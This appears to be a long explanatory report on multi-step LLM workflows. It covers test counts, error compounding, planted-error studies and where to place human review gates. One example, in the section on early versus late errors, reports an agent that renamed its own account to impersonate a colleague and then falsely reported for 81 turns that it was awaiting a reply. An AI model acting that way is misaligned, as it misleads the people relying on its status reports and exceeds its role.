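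An edit to one prompt can affect later steps much as a new model can. Suppose the library's designer tells the first step to keep each reason under five words. The table is now easier to read, but the explanation about the evening bus disappears from every page the second step writes, even though the second prompt hasn't changed since it passed its tests.

### Counting the tests for five steps

Suppose the library's workflow grows to five steps. Letters now arrive in several languages, so step 1 translates them. Step 2 turns each letter into a row, step 3 groups similar reasons, step 4 drafts the page for the council, and step 5 rewrites the page as a notice for the library door.

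Testing each of the five steps alone and each of the four adjacent pairs takes nine tests for the first version. If the designer then edits step 2, eight of those tests have to be repeated. Step 2 needs retesting, and so do steps 3, 4 and 5, after the designer replaces their saved inputs, which came from the old step 2. All four pairs also need retesting, including 1–2, because the new prompt may no longer handle the translations from step 1.

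Each test needs several cases, and each case needs repeating because outputs vary. The last column assumes 20 cases, run three times each.

| What changes | Steps tested alone | Pairs tested | Total tests | Results to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 540 |
| Step 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 480 |
| Step 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 360 |
| Step 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 240 |
| Step 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 120 |
| The model behind every step | 5 | 4 | 9 | 540 |

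A program can check the format of all 540 results almost instantly. If a person has to read them, at a minute each, changing the model requires nine hours of reading, and editing the last step requires two.

Editing each of the five steps once takes 29 tests in total, about three times as many as the first version needed. With *n* steps, the first version needs 2*n* − 1 tests, and editing every step once needs *n*² + *n* − 1. A ten-step workflow therefore needs 19 tests for the first version and 109 for the edits. Retesting grows much faster than the workflow because a longer workflow has more prompts to edit and, on average, more steps after each edit.

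It makes sense to draft all five prompts roughly and run them together a few times before building full test sets. The storyteller only found out what his outline should contain when he saw what the next step did with it. After those runs, it makes sense to build the test sets from step 1 onwards to settle the early prompts first, because edits to them cause the most rework.

The designer can also run fewer cases. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compared 14 ways of choosing a subset of tests for AI agents. Using a fifth of the tasks, a method that divides them into categories estimated the success rate most accurately on five of ten benchmarks. No method was best at both estimating the success rate and exposing failures early, and after an edit the designer mostly wants to find failures. For the library, that means keeping the letter from the couple who disagree, even though hardly any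 letters are like it.

The designer can also run fewer tests by testing only the edited step, each pair of steps that includes it, and the whole workflow once. An edit to step 2 then needs four tests instead of eight. If the notice on the door comes out wrong, the designer will know that the edit caused a problem somewhere after step 3, but not whether the problem was in the page or the notice.

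## How an error in one step reaches the final answer

Suppose each of the library's five steps turns a correct input into a correct output 95% of the time. The chance that all five outputs are correct is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Nearly a quarter of runs will contain an error, even though each prompt looked good when the designer tested it.

If the final answer is right only when every step is right, a workflow of *n* steps, each right with probability *q*, succeeds with probability *q*ⁿ. When *q* is 0.95, ten steps succeed about 60% of the time and twenty steps about 36%. Even when *q* is 0.99, the chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps.

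A designer can also work backwards from a target success rate. For 90% success over 20 steps, each step needs a reliability of about 0.995, or roughly one error in 200. Such high reliability is hard to confirm by testing. A step with a reliability of only 0.95 will still get 20 different test letters right about 36% of the time, so a clean result on 20 letters is weak evidence that the step is reliable enough.

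If the steps differ in reliability, the designer multiplies their individual success rates. A chain with four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.80 succeeds about 77% of the time, as does a chain of five steps at 0.95. Making the four good steps perfect would raise the first chain's rate to only 80%.

### Shared causes and repairs

The usual derivation of the formula assumes that steps fail independently. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a version of the formula holds without that assumption. Step reliability is the chance that a step is right given that every earlier step was right. If it is at least 95% for each of n steps, the chance of an error-free run is at least 0.95ⁿ, however the steps affect one another.

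Independence does matter if the designer has measured only how often each step fails overall. Suppose all five steps fail on the same 5% of letters, perhaps those in bad handwriting. The whole workflow then succeeds on 95% of letters, instead of the 77% expected if the steps failed independently.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of reliability in long agent tasks, found that reliability fell faster with task length than it would if steps failed independently, and attributed this to positive correlation between errors. But if each step's failure rate stays the same, positive correlation makes an error-free run more likely. A more likely explanation is that later steps fail more often, or that longer tasks contain harder steps.

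The formula also assumes that later steps never correct earlier errors. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025), which deals with questions that require several linked facts, concludes that small errors at each step are bound to grow into catastrophic ones, but this follows only if later steps can't correct them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the corresponding formula for failure as a coarse upper bound, since later agents can partly compensate for earlier errors. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes the chance that no error occurred along the way from the chance that the final answer is correct.

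A step can repair an earlier error by returning a correct output despite a wrong input. Let *r* be the probability that it does so, and let *q* be the probability that a step returns a correct output when its input is correct. If one step's output is correct with probability *p*, the next step's output is correct with probability *qp* + *r*(1 − *p*). The table shows how much repair can matter, using *q* = 0.95 and invented values of *r*.

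| Number of steps | No repair | 10% of wrong inputs repaired | 30% of wrong inputs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

Without repair, the chance of a correct final answer keeps falling towards zero as the workflow gets longer, whereas with repair it levels off. Over 20 steps, repairing one wrong input in ten helps more than cutting each step's error rate from 5% to 3%, which would raise success only to 54%. The success rate therefore depends heavily on how often real steps repair wrong inputs, which is hard to estimate from tests that give each step a correct input.

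### Errors that grow and errors that shrink

So far an output has been either right or wrong. Many errors also have a size, such as a count that is off by two. For these, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, derive a bound on how far a pipeline can drift from the result it should have produced:

error after step *k* ≤ step *k*'s own error + *L*ₖ × error after step *k* − 1

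The magnification factor *L*ₖ is the most that step *k* can multiply a discrepancy in its input. An input that is off by 3 can throw the output off by up to 6 if the factor is 2, but only up to 1.5 if the factor is 0.5. These amounts are in addition to any error the step itself makes.

Suppose every step adds an error of 1 unit. The bound then allows these total errors:

| After step | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
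|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 20 | 1,048,575 |

If each step halves the error it receives and adds a fixed amount of its own, the total never exceeds twice that amount, however long the pipeline. If each step passes the error on unchanged, the total grows by the same amount at every step. If each step doubles the error it receives, adding just 0.0001 per step could produce a total of about 105 after 20 steps. These are the worst cases that the bound allows, and actual errors may partly cancel.

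Both kinds of step can occur at the library. Suppose 32 of the 60 letters object to the earlier closing but the table shows only 30. A step that writes "about half the letters object" absorbs the mistake, but one that writes "most people object" for anything over half, and "opinion is divided" otherwise, gives the council the wrong message. The program that counts the letters adds no error, but it passes on any error in the table's rows.

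Rocha and colleagues derived the bound for mathematical functions fitted to data and did not measure it on text from language models. The bound holds for any consistent measure of distance, but there is no obvious way to measure how far apart two summaries are. A designer can still look for the steps where a small difference in the input could change the conclusion.

The position of an error can also matter, because the bound multiplies an error from the first step by every later factor but leaves an error from the last step unchanged. Early errors can therefore do more harm than late ones if the factors are mostly above 1, and less if they are mostly below 1.

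### Errors that stay in the context

A step may receive only the previous step's output or everything written so far. In the second case, an old error stays in the text the model reads, even if the current step doesn't directly need the part that contains it.

Liu and colleagues sketch what could happen if such errors make later ones more likely. In their model, a step's failure rate is a baseline rate plus a constant, *c*, times the sum of the failure rates of all earlier steps. If every step has the same baseline, the failure rate at step *t* is the baseline multiplied by (1 + *c*)ᵗ⁻¹.

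With a baseline of 2% and *c* at 0.1, for example, the failure rate reaches 4.7% at step 10 and 12.2% at step 20. A run of 20 steps would contain 1.1 errors on average, instead of 0.4 at a constant 2%. The formula gives a failure rate above 100% by step 43, so it can't hold indefinitely. Liu and colleagues did not fit the baseline or *c* to any data, and they offer the model only as a rough, qualitative picture.

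*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) provides some evidence that a model errs more once its own earlier errors are in its context, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. The researchers checked failed agent runs by hand for agents that repeated a mistake until the run collapsed, or that attributed a failure to the wrong cause because of what they had written earlier. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches and other tools. The figure was 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

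These figures are rough. The researchers acknowledge that judging whether a step in these tasks was correct is partly subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake simply because it doesn't know how to do the task, and so would have made it with a clean context too.

A designer can limit the effect by passing on less text, much as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did with their story chain. But a shorter context may leave out information a later step would need to detect an error.

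### Planting errors on purpose

Researchers can test what an error does by planting one and seeing whether the final answer changes. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* with GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems that take two to eight steps. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. It worked through each problem in a single reply, so these were steps in a chain of reasoning, not separate calls with their own prompts.

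The researchers took correct solutions and changed one step. They either altered a number slightly (a numeric error) or replaced an operation with its opposite, such as addition with subtraction (a symbolic error). The model then had to continue from the altered step.

| Steps in the solution | Type of error | Step altered | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
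| 4 | Numeric | 2 | 95.75% | 81.11% | 14.64 |
| 4 | Numeric | 3 | 95.75% | 66.19% | 29.56 |
| 4 | Numeric | 4 | 95.75% | 44.06% | 51.69 |
| 3 | Symbolic | 2 | 96.19% | 78.28% | 17.91 |
| 3 | Symbolic | 3 | 96.19% | 39.41% | 56.78 |
| 2 | Symbolic | 2 | 98.85% | 54.88% | 43.97 |

In one example, a baker makes 120 cookies, sells a quarter of them and bakes 30 more. When the first step gives the number sold as 25, the model corrects it to 30 and reaches the right answer, 120. But when the last step adds 90 and 30 to get 115, the model leaves the total uncorrected.

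Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model becomes committed to its line of reasoning as it goes on, and so less able to correct itself. Their experiment doesn't measure commitment, and a simpler explanation is that an error in the last step has no later step to repair it. For the four-step problems, each additional step after the error roughly halves the drop. This is about what we would expect if each later step repaired half of the errors it received, but three figures could fit many other explanations.

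The steep rise in the table also conflicts with an appendix to the same paper, which gives the drops for numeric errors as 59.92 points at step 2, 60.47 at step 3 and 61.70 at step 4. On those figures, position hardly matters. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the table's result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily. Symbolic errors do get worse towards the end in both the table and the appendix, but the appendix compares the last step of a two-step solution (a drop of 69.67 points) with the last step of a four-step one (80.80), which provides little evidence about early errors.

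In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in systems closer to a workflow, where several agents pass messages to one another. They tested three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a plain sequence, a vote and a debate. The questions came from HotpotQA, where an answer requires facts from more than one Wikipedia article. A typical planted error changed a name, date or quantity.

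Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the input that all the agents shared, compared with about 2 to 4 points when the error reached only one agent directly. The largest model was the most accurate in every arrangement before the errors were added, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when all its agents received the error.

The arrangement of the agents also affected how much accuracy fell. With one of the smaller models and a shared error, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh of agents, but only from 34% to 28% in a system with rounds of feedback. Both systems started with low accuracy, so a stronger workflow might respond differently.

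To estimate roughly how much an error would be magnified, the same researchers also measured how much a change in each agent's input altered its output, then combined these measurements along the path the messages took. The combined estimates ranked the effects of errors on the final output well, and their average correlation with the measured effects was 0.84. A direct prediction from the planted error to the final output had a correlation of 0.47.

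The method was less reliable at estimating the size of the effects. For questions about photosynthesis, it ranked the effects fairly well, but its estimates were off by an average of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes were scored by a language model whose instructions included information about the planted error, which it was supposed to ignore. That could have biased the scores, although the direct prediction used the same scores.

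### Whether early or late errors matter more

Zhang and colleagues say their finding corrects the common view that early errors do the most damage, but a study of failed agents supports that view. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced each of 95 failed runs from six systems back to the earliest fault that contributed to the failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length.

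In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the next 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, and the run ended with nothing done.

Zhang and colleagues examined how often an error makes the final answer wrong. Wang and colleagues started from wrong answers and looked for where the error came from, so they would miss an early error that a later step repaired, which Zhang and colleagues would count.

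However, this difference doesn't settle the matter. If the arithmetic model made numeric errors equally often at steps 2, 3 and 4, and each error led to a wrong answer at the rate in the table, about 54% of the failures would come from step 4 and only 15% from step 2. Early errors must be more common or harder to repair for most failures to start early, as they did with the agents.

Both are plausible for agents. Most of the faults that Wang and colleagues found were wrong decisions or invented facts. Unlike a wrong sum, which conflicts with the numbers in the question, a poor plan may not conflict with anything in the model's context, and every later action can follow sensibly from it.

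The method may also exaggerate the difference. The annotation rules required marking the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure, which biases the results towards early steps. A language model did the annotation, and tracing a failure to one step is difficult even for people. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that late errors are dangerous when little work remains that could repair them, and early ones when nothing available to later steps suggests a mistake.

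### What a later step can still see

One possible reason for the conflict is that the arithmetic model still had the original question, including the 120 cookies and the quarter, in its input when it got the number sold wrong. If the same job runs as a workflow and the first step passes on only "95 cookies left", the next step adds the 30 new ones and gets 125. This addition is correct, and the step has no information in its input that could show that 95 was wrong.

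A step can't check an output against information it doesn't have, such as the original question. It might still catch an absurd value, such as 300 cookies remaining from a batch known to contain 120, but it will miss a plausible mistake. Only an experiment can show whether a step that does have the question will use it to repair an error.

The GSM8K experiment tested the model only when it had the question, and the model often recovered from early errors. The experiment does not show whether the model would still recover without the question.

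Yu and colleagues' benchmark comes closer. Each agent's prompt included the question, and an error that reached one agent did far less harm than an error in the input they all shared. The explanation predicts this, since the other agents still had a clean input. But the shared error also reached more agents, and that alone could account for much of the difference. The researchers did not compare agents that could see the question with agents that couldn't.

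Liu and colleagues varied how much information a later step received, using pairs of mathematics problems. Four DeepSeek models solved the second problem 36.2% of the time with no information about the first. This rose to 57.2% when the prompt included an answer to the first problem, and to 58.3% when it also included the reasoning. But the second problem didn't depend on the first, so the gain can't have come from correcting an earlier error. The instructions also differed between the prompts. Changing what a prompt contains can therefore change accuracy for reasons unrelated to recovery from an earlier error.

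A designer can't count on agents to correct an error just because they have access to evidence against it. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the run contradicted the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on that evidence. The sample excludes runs where an agent used such evidence and succeeded, so these figures don't show how often access helps.

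None of these studies tested this explanation directly. To do so, researchers could plant the same error at the same hand-off and run the later steps with and without the original question in their prompts. They would also run both versions without the planted error, to measure how the question alone affects accuracy. If the explanation is right, the error should reduce accuracy less when the later steps have the question, and the question should help most when the error comes early.

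Suppose step 1 of a workflow mistranslates a Polish letter, so that "I do not object" becomes "I object". Step 2 then labels the letter an objection and quotes the mistranslated sentence in support. The quotation matches the translation, so the label looks well supported in every later step and to anyone who checks it against the English text.

Step 2 could catch the missing "not" if it also received the Polish letter. Giving the letter to every later step would create more chances to catch the error, but it would also bring back the long prompts and the names and addresses that the designer had deliberately left out. A compromise is to add a column to the table for the original Polish sentence, next to its translation. A later step, or a person who reads Polish, could then compare the two without the whole letter.

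## Choosing which steps to check as the number of steps grows

At the library, someone who reads Polish could check one hand-off in a few minutes by comparing each translated sentence with its original. A workflow of ten steps has nine hand-offs and a final answer, and one of a hundred steps has ninety-nine hand-offs, so at some point the designer has to choose which outputs a person will read. Checking every output may take longer than doing the job by hand. Checking only the final answer means reading one text, but if it is wrong, the workflow may have to repeat every step.

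### A check as a fixed cost

The economic theory of Demirer and colleagues, in which a worker checks only the last output of a block, puts a price on this choice. If the output is wrong, the model runs the whole block again and the worker checks again, until an attempt succeeds. The expected time is:

time for a block = time for one check ÷ probability that every step in the block succeeds

The time for one check includes writing the request. The probability that a block runs without error is the product of its steps' reliabilities. A block that succeeds half the time needs two checks on average, and one that succeeds a tenth of the time needs ten.

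A check takes the same time however many steps it covers, so neighbouring steps can share one. In one of the paper's examples, reading its time units as minutes, a step takes 8 minutes by hand or 6 minutes to check, and the model gets it right 70% of the time. Using the model for one such step would take 8.6 minutes on average, so the worker does it by hand. Two such steps in a row would take 12.2 minutes with the model and a shared check, compared with 16 by hand, so the worker uses the model for both. If a step that the model does badly comes between them, the saving disappears.

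By the same logic, a firm can save time by giving the model a step that it usually gets wrong. In another example, with three steps, the model succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time, and a worker could do that step in 6 minutes. The fastest plan still gives all three steps to the model and checks only the last output, which takes 15.6 minutes on average. Judging each step separately would leave the first two to the worker and take 35.4 minutes. Most of the saving comes from the first step, which takes 25 minutes to do or to check but almost always goes right when the model does it. The model is also given the middle step because it lies between two steps that the firm wants in the same block.

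This plan depends on a four-minute check that catches every mistake. If the check instead missed 30% of faulty blocks, the worker would accept a wrong answer in 47% of jobs, because each attempt at the three steps is right only 26% of the time. That would fall to 3% if the worker did the first two steps by hand without error.

If checking several steps together saves time, people should tend to give AI steps that are next to each other. To test this, Demirer and colleagues used O\*NET, a database that breaks more than 850 American occupations into about 18,000 tasks, together with records of which tasks people bring to Claude. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so a language model supplied the order. Runs of AI-executed tasks averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than when the tasks were shuffled at random. In a catalogue of business processes whose order practitioners had recorded,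 the average was 1.16, again longer than expected by chance.

AI was also about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to execute a task if it executed the task just before or after, after accounting for differences between occupations or types of task. Whether AI executed a task two places away made little difference. In the business processes, AI use was lower where the steps suited to AI were more scattered, but the researchers could not detect this effect in the occupations.

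These results fit the theory but don't show that people skip checks. An average of 1.45 tasks per run means more than half of the runs contained only one task. The researchers also counted a task as AI-executed whether people used Claude to automate it or only to help with it, so someone who read every output before moving on would produce the same clusters. The paper describes the results as associations, not causal effects.

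### Ten steps at six minutes a check

The figures below apply the paper's formula to a workflow invented for this report, which has ten equally reliable steps. Each check takes 6 minutes and is always correct, and the model reruns any block that fails.

| When the reviewer checks | Expected minutes, step reliability 0.8 | Expected minutes, step reliability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 75.0 | 63.2 |
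| After every fifth step | 36.6 | 15.5 |
| Only at the end | 55.9 | 10.0 |

When each of ten steps has a reliability of 0.8, the whole run succeeds only 11% of the time, so a reviewer who checks only at the end reads about nine answers on average to find a good one. A check halfway through avoids most of that reading. When step reliability is 0.95, the whole run succeeds 60% of the time, and the halfway check takes more time than it saves.

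The table counts only the reviewer's time. With the less reliable steps, checking every step takes 12.5 model calls on average, checking every fifth takes 30.5, and checking only at the end takes 93. Demirer and colleagues treat these calls as free, as they would be under a flat subscription. A firm that pays for each call, or a reviewer who has to wait for them, would prefer shorter blocks.

The best block length follows from the same formula. Let *b* be the number of steps in a block, *q* the step reliability and *c* the time for one check. The checking time per step is then:

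*c* ÷ (*b* × *q*ᵇ)

A longer block divides the check among more steps but lowers the chance of success, *q*ᵇ. The time per step is smallest when *b* × *q*ᵇ is largest, or equivalently when ln *b* + *b* ln *q* is largest. Setting the derivative, 1/*b* + ln *q*, to zero gives:

best block length = 1 ÷ ln(1/*q*)

The best block length is about 4.5 steps when *q* is 0.8, 9.5 when it is 0.9, 19.5 when it is 0.95 and 99.5 when it is 0.99. As a rule of thumb, a block should be about as long as the stretch of work in which one failure is likely. At the best length, an attempt succeeds about 37% of the time whatever the value of *q*, so the reviewer rejects almost two attempts in three. Few people would choose to work that way, and it is efficient only because the formula counts nothing but checking time.

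If the best block length stays the same, doubling the number of steps in a workflow doubles the number of blocks and checks. A workflow of *n* steps has *n* × ln(1/*q*) blocks, and each block needs about 2.7 checks. At a step reliability *q* of 0.8, 100 steps need about 61 checks and 1,000 steps need about 607. Raising the reliability to 0.95 reduces the number for 100 steps to about 14, but it still grows in proportion to the number of steps.

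Checking time rises much faster for a reviewer who checks only the final output. With 100 steps, each 0.8 reliable, finding one correct answer would take about 56,000 years of six-minute checks. An end check that worked well for a short workflow can therefore become impractical as steps are added, even if none of the steps becomes less reliable.

Real steps differ in reliability and in how long their outputs take to check, so equal blocks may not be best. If the last output is always checked, ten steps allow 512 ways to place the checks. Demirer and colleagues' method avoids comparing them all separately by finding the best plan for the first step, then for the first two, and so on, reusing earlier results. If the model does every step, this requires evaluating only 55 possible blocks, which a spreadsheet can do. The method relies on the designer's estimates of each step's reliability, so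 poor estimates can lead to a poor plan.

### When checks miss errors and reruns repeat them

Reviewers do approve faulty work. Suppose that each check in the invented workflow misses 30% of faulty blocks and never rejects a good one. If a block succeeds with probability *p*, the reviewer accepts an attempt with probability *p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), and only the *p* part of that is correct. Assuming that no later step repairs an error, the results are:

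| When the reviewer checks | Final answer right, reliability 0.8 | Expected minutes | Final answer right, reliability 0.95 | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 49% | 69.8 | 85% | 62.2 |
| After every fifth step | 38% | 22.7 | 85% | 14.3 |
| Only at the end | 29% | 16.0 | 83% | 8.3 |

With the less reliable steps, the end check now takes the least time, 16 minutes instead of 55.9, because the reruns end early whenever the reviewer misses an error. A manager who recorded only review times would think this careless reviewer was the more efficient one. Checking every fifth step saves 47 minutes compared with checking every step, but lowers the chance of a correct answer from 49% to 38%, so the designer has to decide whether the time saved justifies the lower chance.

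With the more reliable steps, the choice hardly affects accuracy because most blocks are right before review. An end check gives almost the same result in about an eighth of the time. Frequent gates are therefore most useful where steps fail often, provided that the reviewer judges one step at least as well as a whole block.

The formula also treats each rerun as a fresh attempt. This is reasonable if the error was random, but a model that turned "I do not object" into "I object" may well do it again with the same letter and prompt. If every error repeated in this way, the end check would reject 89% of ten-step jobs at a step reliability of 0.8, and rerunning them would not help. Someone would have to find and fix the faulty step, which takes time that the formula leaves out. Short blocks help because a reviewer who rejects a single step's output knows where the error is, whereas an error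 in the final answer could have come from any of ten steps.

Long blocks may also take longer to read. Demirer and colleagues say in a footnote that extending a block can still save time as long as the extra reading takes less time than handling the added step separately. They are right, but the extra reading can make the best block much shorter. Suppose a check takes 6 minutes for one step and 2 more for each additional step in the block. At a reliability of 0.8, checking only at the end now takes 223.5 minutes and checking every fifth step takes 85.4. Checking every step still takes 75, and checking every second step is quickest at 62.5.

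At a reliability of 0.95, checking after every fifth step now takes 36.2 minutes, compared with 40.1 for a single check at the end. If reading time were fully proportional to the number of steps, checking in blocks would save no time, because the reviewer would read just as much and reread more after each failure. How much a reviewer needs to read before approving a block therefore matters as much as how reliable the steps are. A designer can measure this by timing a few reviews of short and long blocks.

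### An experiment with gates

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted errors in a real pipeline to compare gates with an end check. The pipeline used four agents to produce reports on company finances. The first extracted figures from official filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, and the third turned these into 300 to 500 words of prose. The fourth checked the report for internal consistency but had no access to the filings.

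The researchers used 140 questions about real companies and had a program alter 346 figures in the first agent's output, changing amounts of money by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. In the paper's illustration, Boeing's cost of goods appears as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The next agent calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, the writing agent describes "significant cost headwinds", and the last agent approves the report because it is consistent.

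The pipeline ran in three versions, one without checks, one with a check at the end, and one with a check, or gate, at each of the three hand-offs. Every check was a program that compared figures with reference values. When a gate found a wrong figure, it marked the error and added an instruction for the next agent to use the correct value.

| Result | No check | End check | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
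| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no surviving planted error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Score for internal consistency, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gate after the first agent detected 75.4% of the errors, the next gate 51.7%, and the last 10.7%. Singh and Pawar conclude that when a check happens matters more than whether there is one, and they advise designers to prioritize the earliest gate.

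However, the comparison with the end check is unfair because that check could detect an error but not correct it, so it could not lower the survival rate. The difference between 60.7% and 58.4% must be variation between runs or in the measurement. A person who found a wrong figure in a finished report would normally correct it or send the report back.

An end check with that power might have done quite well. In a separate experiment with a different model, a program with reference values flagged 91.9% of the planted errors in the first agent's output and 67.1% in the last agent's. Early checking was better in that experiment too, but by a much smaller margin.

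The same reasoning applies to the consistency scores. Reports with no check and reports with an end check came from the same process, yet their scores differ by 0.28. Gated reports scored 0.23 below those with no check, a smaller difference. Some gated reports did have real gaps, however. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an error, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent failed to include the right one.

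The experiment also favoured the earliest gate by design, because every error entered just before it. That gate couldn't have caught a mistake made by the writer. The last gate's 10.7% is misleading because it is a share of all 346 errors, and only 24.6% of them were still in the text when it reached this gate. The gate caught roughly 43% of the errors that reached it. The 10.7% is low in large part because few errors were left, though Singh and Pawar take it to mean that errors become almost impossible to detect once they are part of a narrative.

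The gates also tended to miss the same errors, so multiplying their miss rates together would overstate how many they catch. If they had missed errors independently, the three gates together would have caught about 89%, but they caught 76.9%. The earliest gate missed 85 errors, and the other two caught only five of these. All three ran the same kind of comparison, so a figure that one missed because of its format or rounding could easily get past the others. Human reviewers who share the same training or checklist may have similar blind spots.

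The later gates may also have helped by repeating corrections that hadn't worked the first time. The earliest gate flagged about three quarters of the errors, but 70.2% of all errors were still in the next agent's output, compared with 92.2% without gates. The agent had often kept a figure that it had been told to replace. After the next gate, the share fell to 24.6%. Singh and Pawar did not run the pipeline with only the earliest gate, so their results don't show that it would have worked nearly as well alone.

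Finally, the gates had reference values, which a reviewer usually lacks. The library wouldn't need a model to make a table of all 60 letters if it already had a correct one. Without reference values, a language model checker flagged 72.0% of the errors in the first agent's output and 50.9% in the last agent's. This fits with errors becoming harder to spot as agents rework them, but some of the errors had probably disappeared from the text by then. In the unchecked runs of the main experiment, about 39% had disappeared by the final report.

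Errors that nobody planted also tend to start early, at least in the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied. But 58 of the 95 faults they traced began while an agent was planning or carrying out an action, and comparing figures would catch few bad decisions. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error, so a gate needs a reliable way to correct what it finds as well as a good position.

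The experiment still supports checking a fact while it is easy to compare with its source. Boeing's cost of goods is one number that a reviewer can look up in a filing. After the writer has turned it into a remark about cost headwinds, the reviewer has to work backwards through a calculation to find the number.

### Spacing a fixed number of reviews

Sometimes the designer knows how many reviews a person can do and only has to decide where to put them. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, study this case for work that a model drafts section by section, such as a long document. They assume that the model's estimate of what the person wants is most accurate just after a review and gets less accurate with every section it writes alone. They also assume that each review removes a fixed share of the error that has built up since the last one.

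If reviewing takes no effort, the gaps between reviews should be nearly equal, because lengthening one gap adds more error than shortening another removes. But if the reviewer rereads the whole draft at every review, later reviews take more effort. Luo and Ding prove that the best gaps then stay the same or get longer as the work goes on. If the effort of rereading rises steeply enough, all the reviews should come at the start.

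Their scheduling method can be applied to a workflow with ten steps and three reviews, assuming that each review halves the error and that the error grows by the same amount with each step since the last review. If the effort of reviewing is ignored, the best times to review are after steps 3, 6 and 9. If the effort of rereading one step's output counts 0.8 times as much as the error in the first unreviewed step, the best times are after steps 1, 3 and 7. The first schedule leaves step 10 unreviewed and the second leaves steps 8 to 10 unreviewed, so a designer who wants a check at the end would have to fix one review at step 10 and place the other two.

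The argument for uneven gaps holds only if the reviewer rereads the whole draft each time. If the reviewer reads only what is new since the previous review, the total reading up to the final review is the same wherever the earlier reviews fall, and equal gaps are best again. A reviewer of a website may well need to reread everything, because a new section can clash with an old one. At the library, someone who has approved the table doesn't need to reread all 60 rows before judging the finished page.

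Luo and Ding also tested schedules with ten steps and three reviews on two tasks, building web pages and writing the related-work section of a research paper. They report that the results support the principle. However, a language model played the human reviewer, and for the paper-writing task it had the original authors' text to compare with the draft. Luo and Ding measured the effort of a review by the length of the draft, so the experiment did not test how a tired or hurried person would review it.

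A fixed schedule may also stop being the best one as people and models improve. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) simulates a workflow in which several specialised stages must all succeed, but there is too little human review to cover them all. In the simulation, reviewing a stage also develops the reviewer's expertise and the model's ability, so the most useful stage to review keeps changing. Choosing which stage to review based on current abilities did better than the best schedule fixed in advance. A simple priority rule kept almost all of the gain, which matters because few organisations would solve a new optimisation problem every day. The size of any benefit in a real workplace would depend on how much people learn from reviewing.

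The problem is simpler when the outputs don't depend on one another. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, divide a limited number of human answers among survey questions whose responses a model has already predicted. A question should get more human answers if it is important or if the model predicts it badly, and fewer if each answer is expensive. In a real 68-question survey, their method matched the accuracy of an equal division with up to 4.5% fewer human answers.

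That is a small saving, even though the questions differed a lot in difficulty. The choice of where to check could matter more in a workflow, because catching an error at one step also keeps it from affecting later steps. But the survey result is a reason to try a simple plan first and see whether a more elaborate one does better.

### Placing checks in a working system

A gate is easier to justify where the output is quick to check. In the ten-step workflow with a reliability of 0.95 and a six-minute end check, an extra gate after step 5 saves time overall only if it takes less than about 1 minute 45 seconds. Checking a list of sources might be that quick, but checking a long analysis probably wouldn't be. When checks are imperfect, a slower gate can still be worthwhile if it catches errors that the end check would miss.

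Some gates exist because a person has to make a decision. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes a ten-stage pipeline for systematic reviews, which collect and combine the published studies on a question. People make decisions at five points: they define the question and the criteria for including studies, settle disagreements about which studies qualify, choose the type of analysis, grade the quality of the evidence, and interpret the results. People would still have to make some of these decisions even if the model were very reliable, because the criteria depend on what the review is for. A formula based on error rates might not put a gate at any of these points.

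In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of the 86 deployed systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Under the simple formula, ten is the best block length when step reliability is about 0.905. The survey didn't measure step reliability, so we can't tell whether these teams intervene too often or too rarely. Some systems may stop within ten steps because their tasks are finished by then, or because company policy requires approval.

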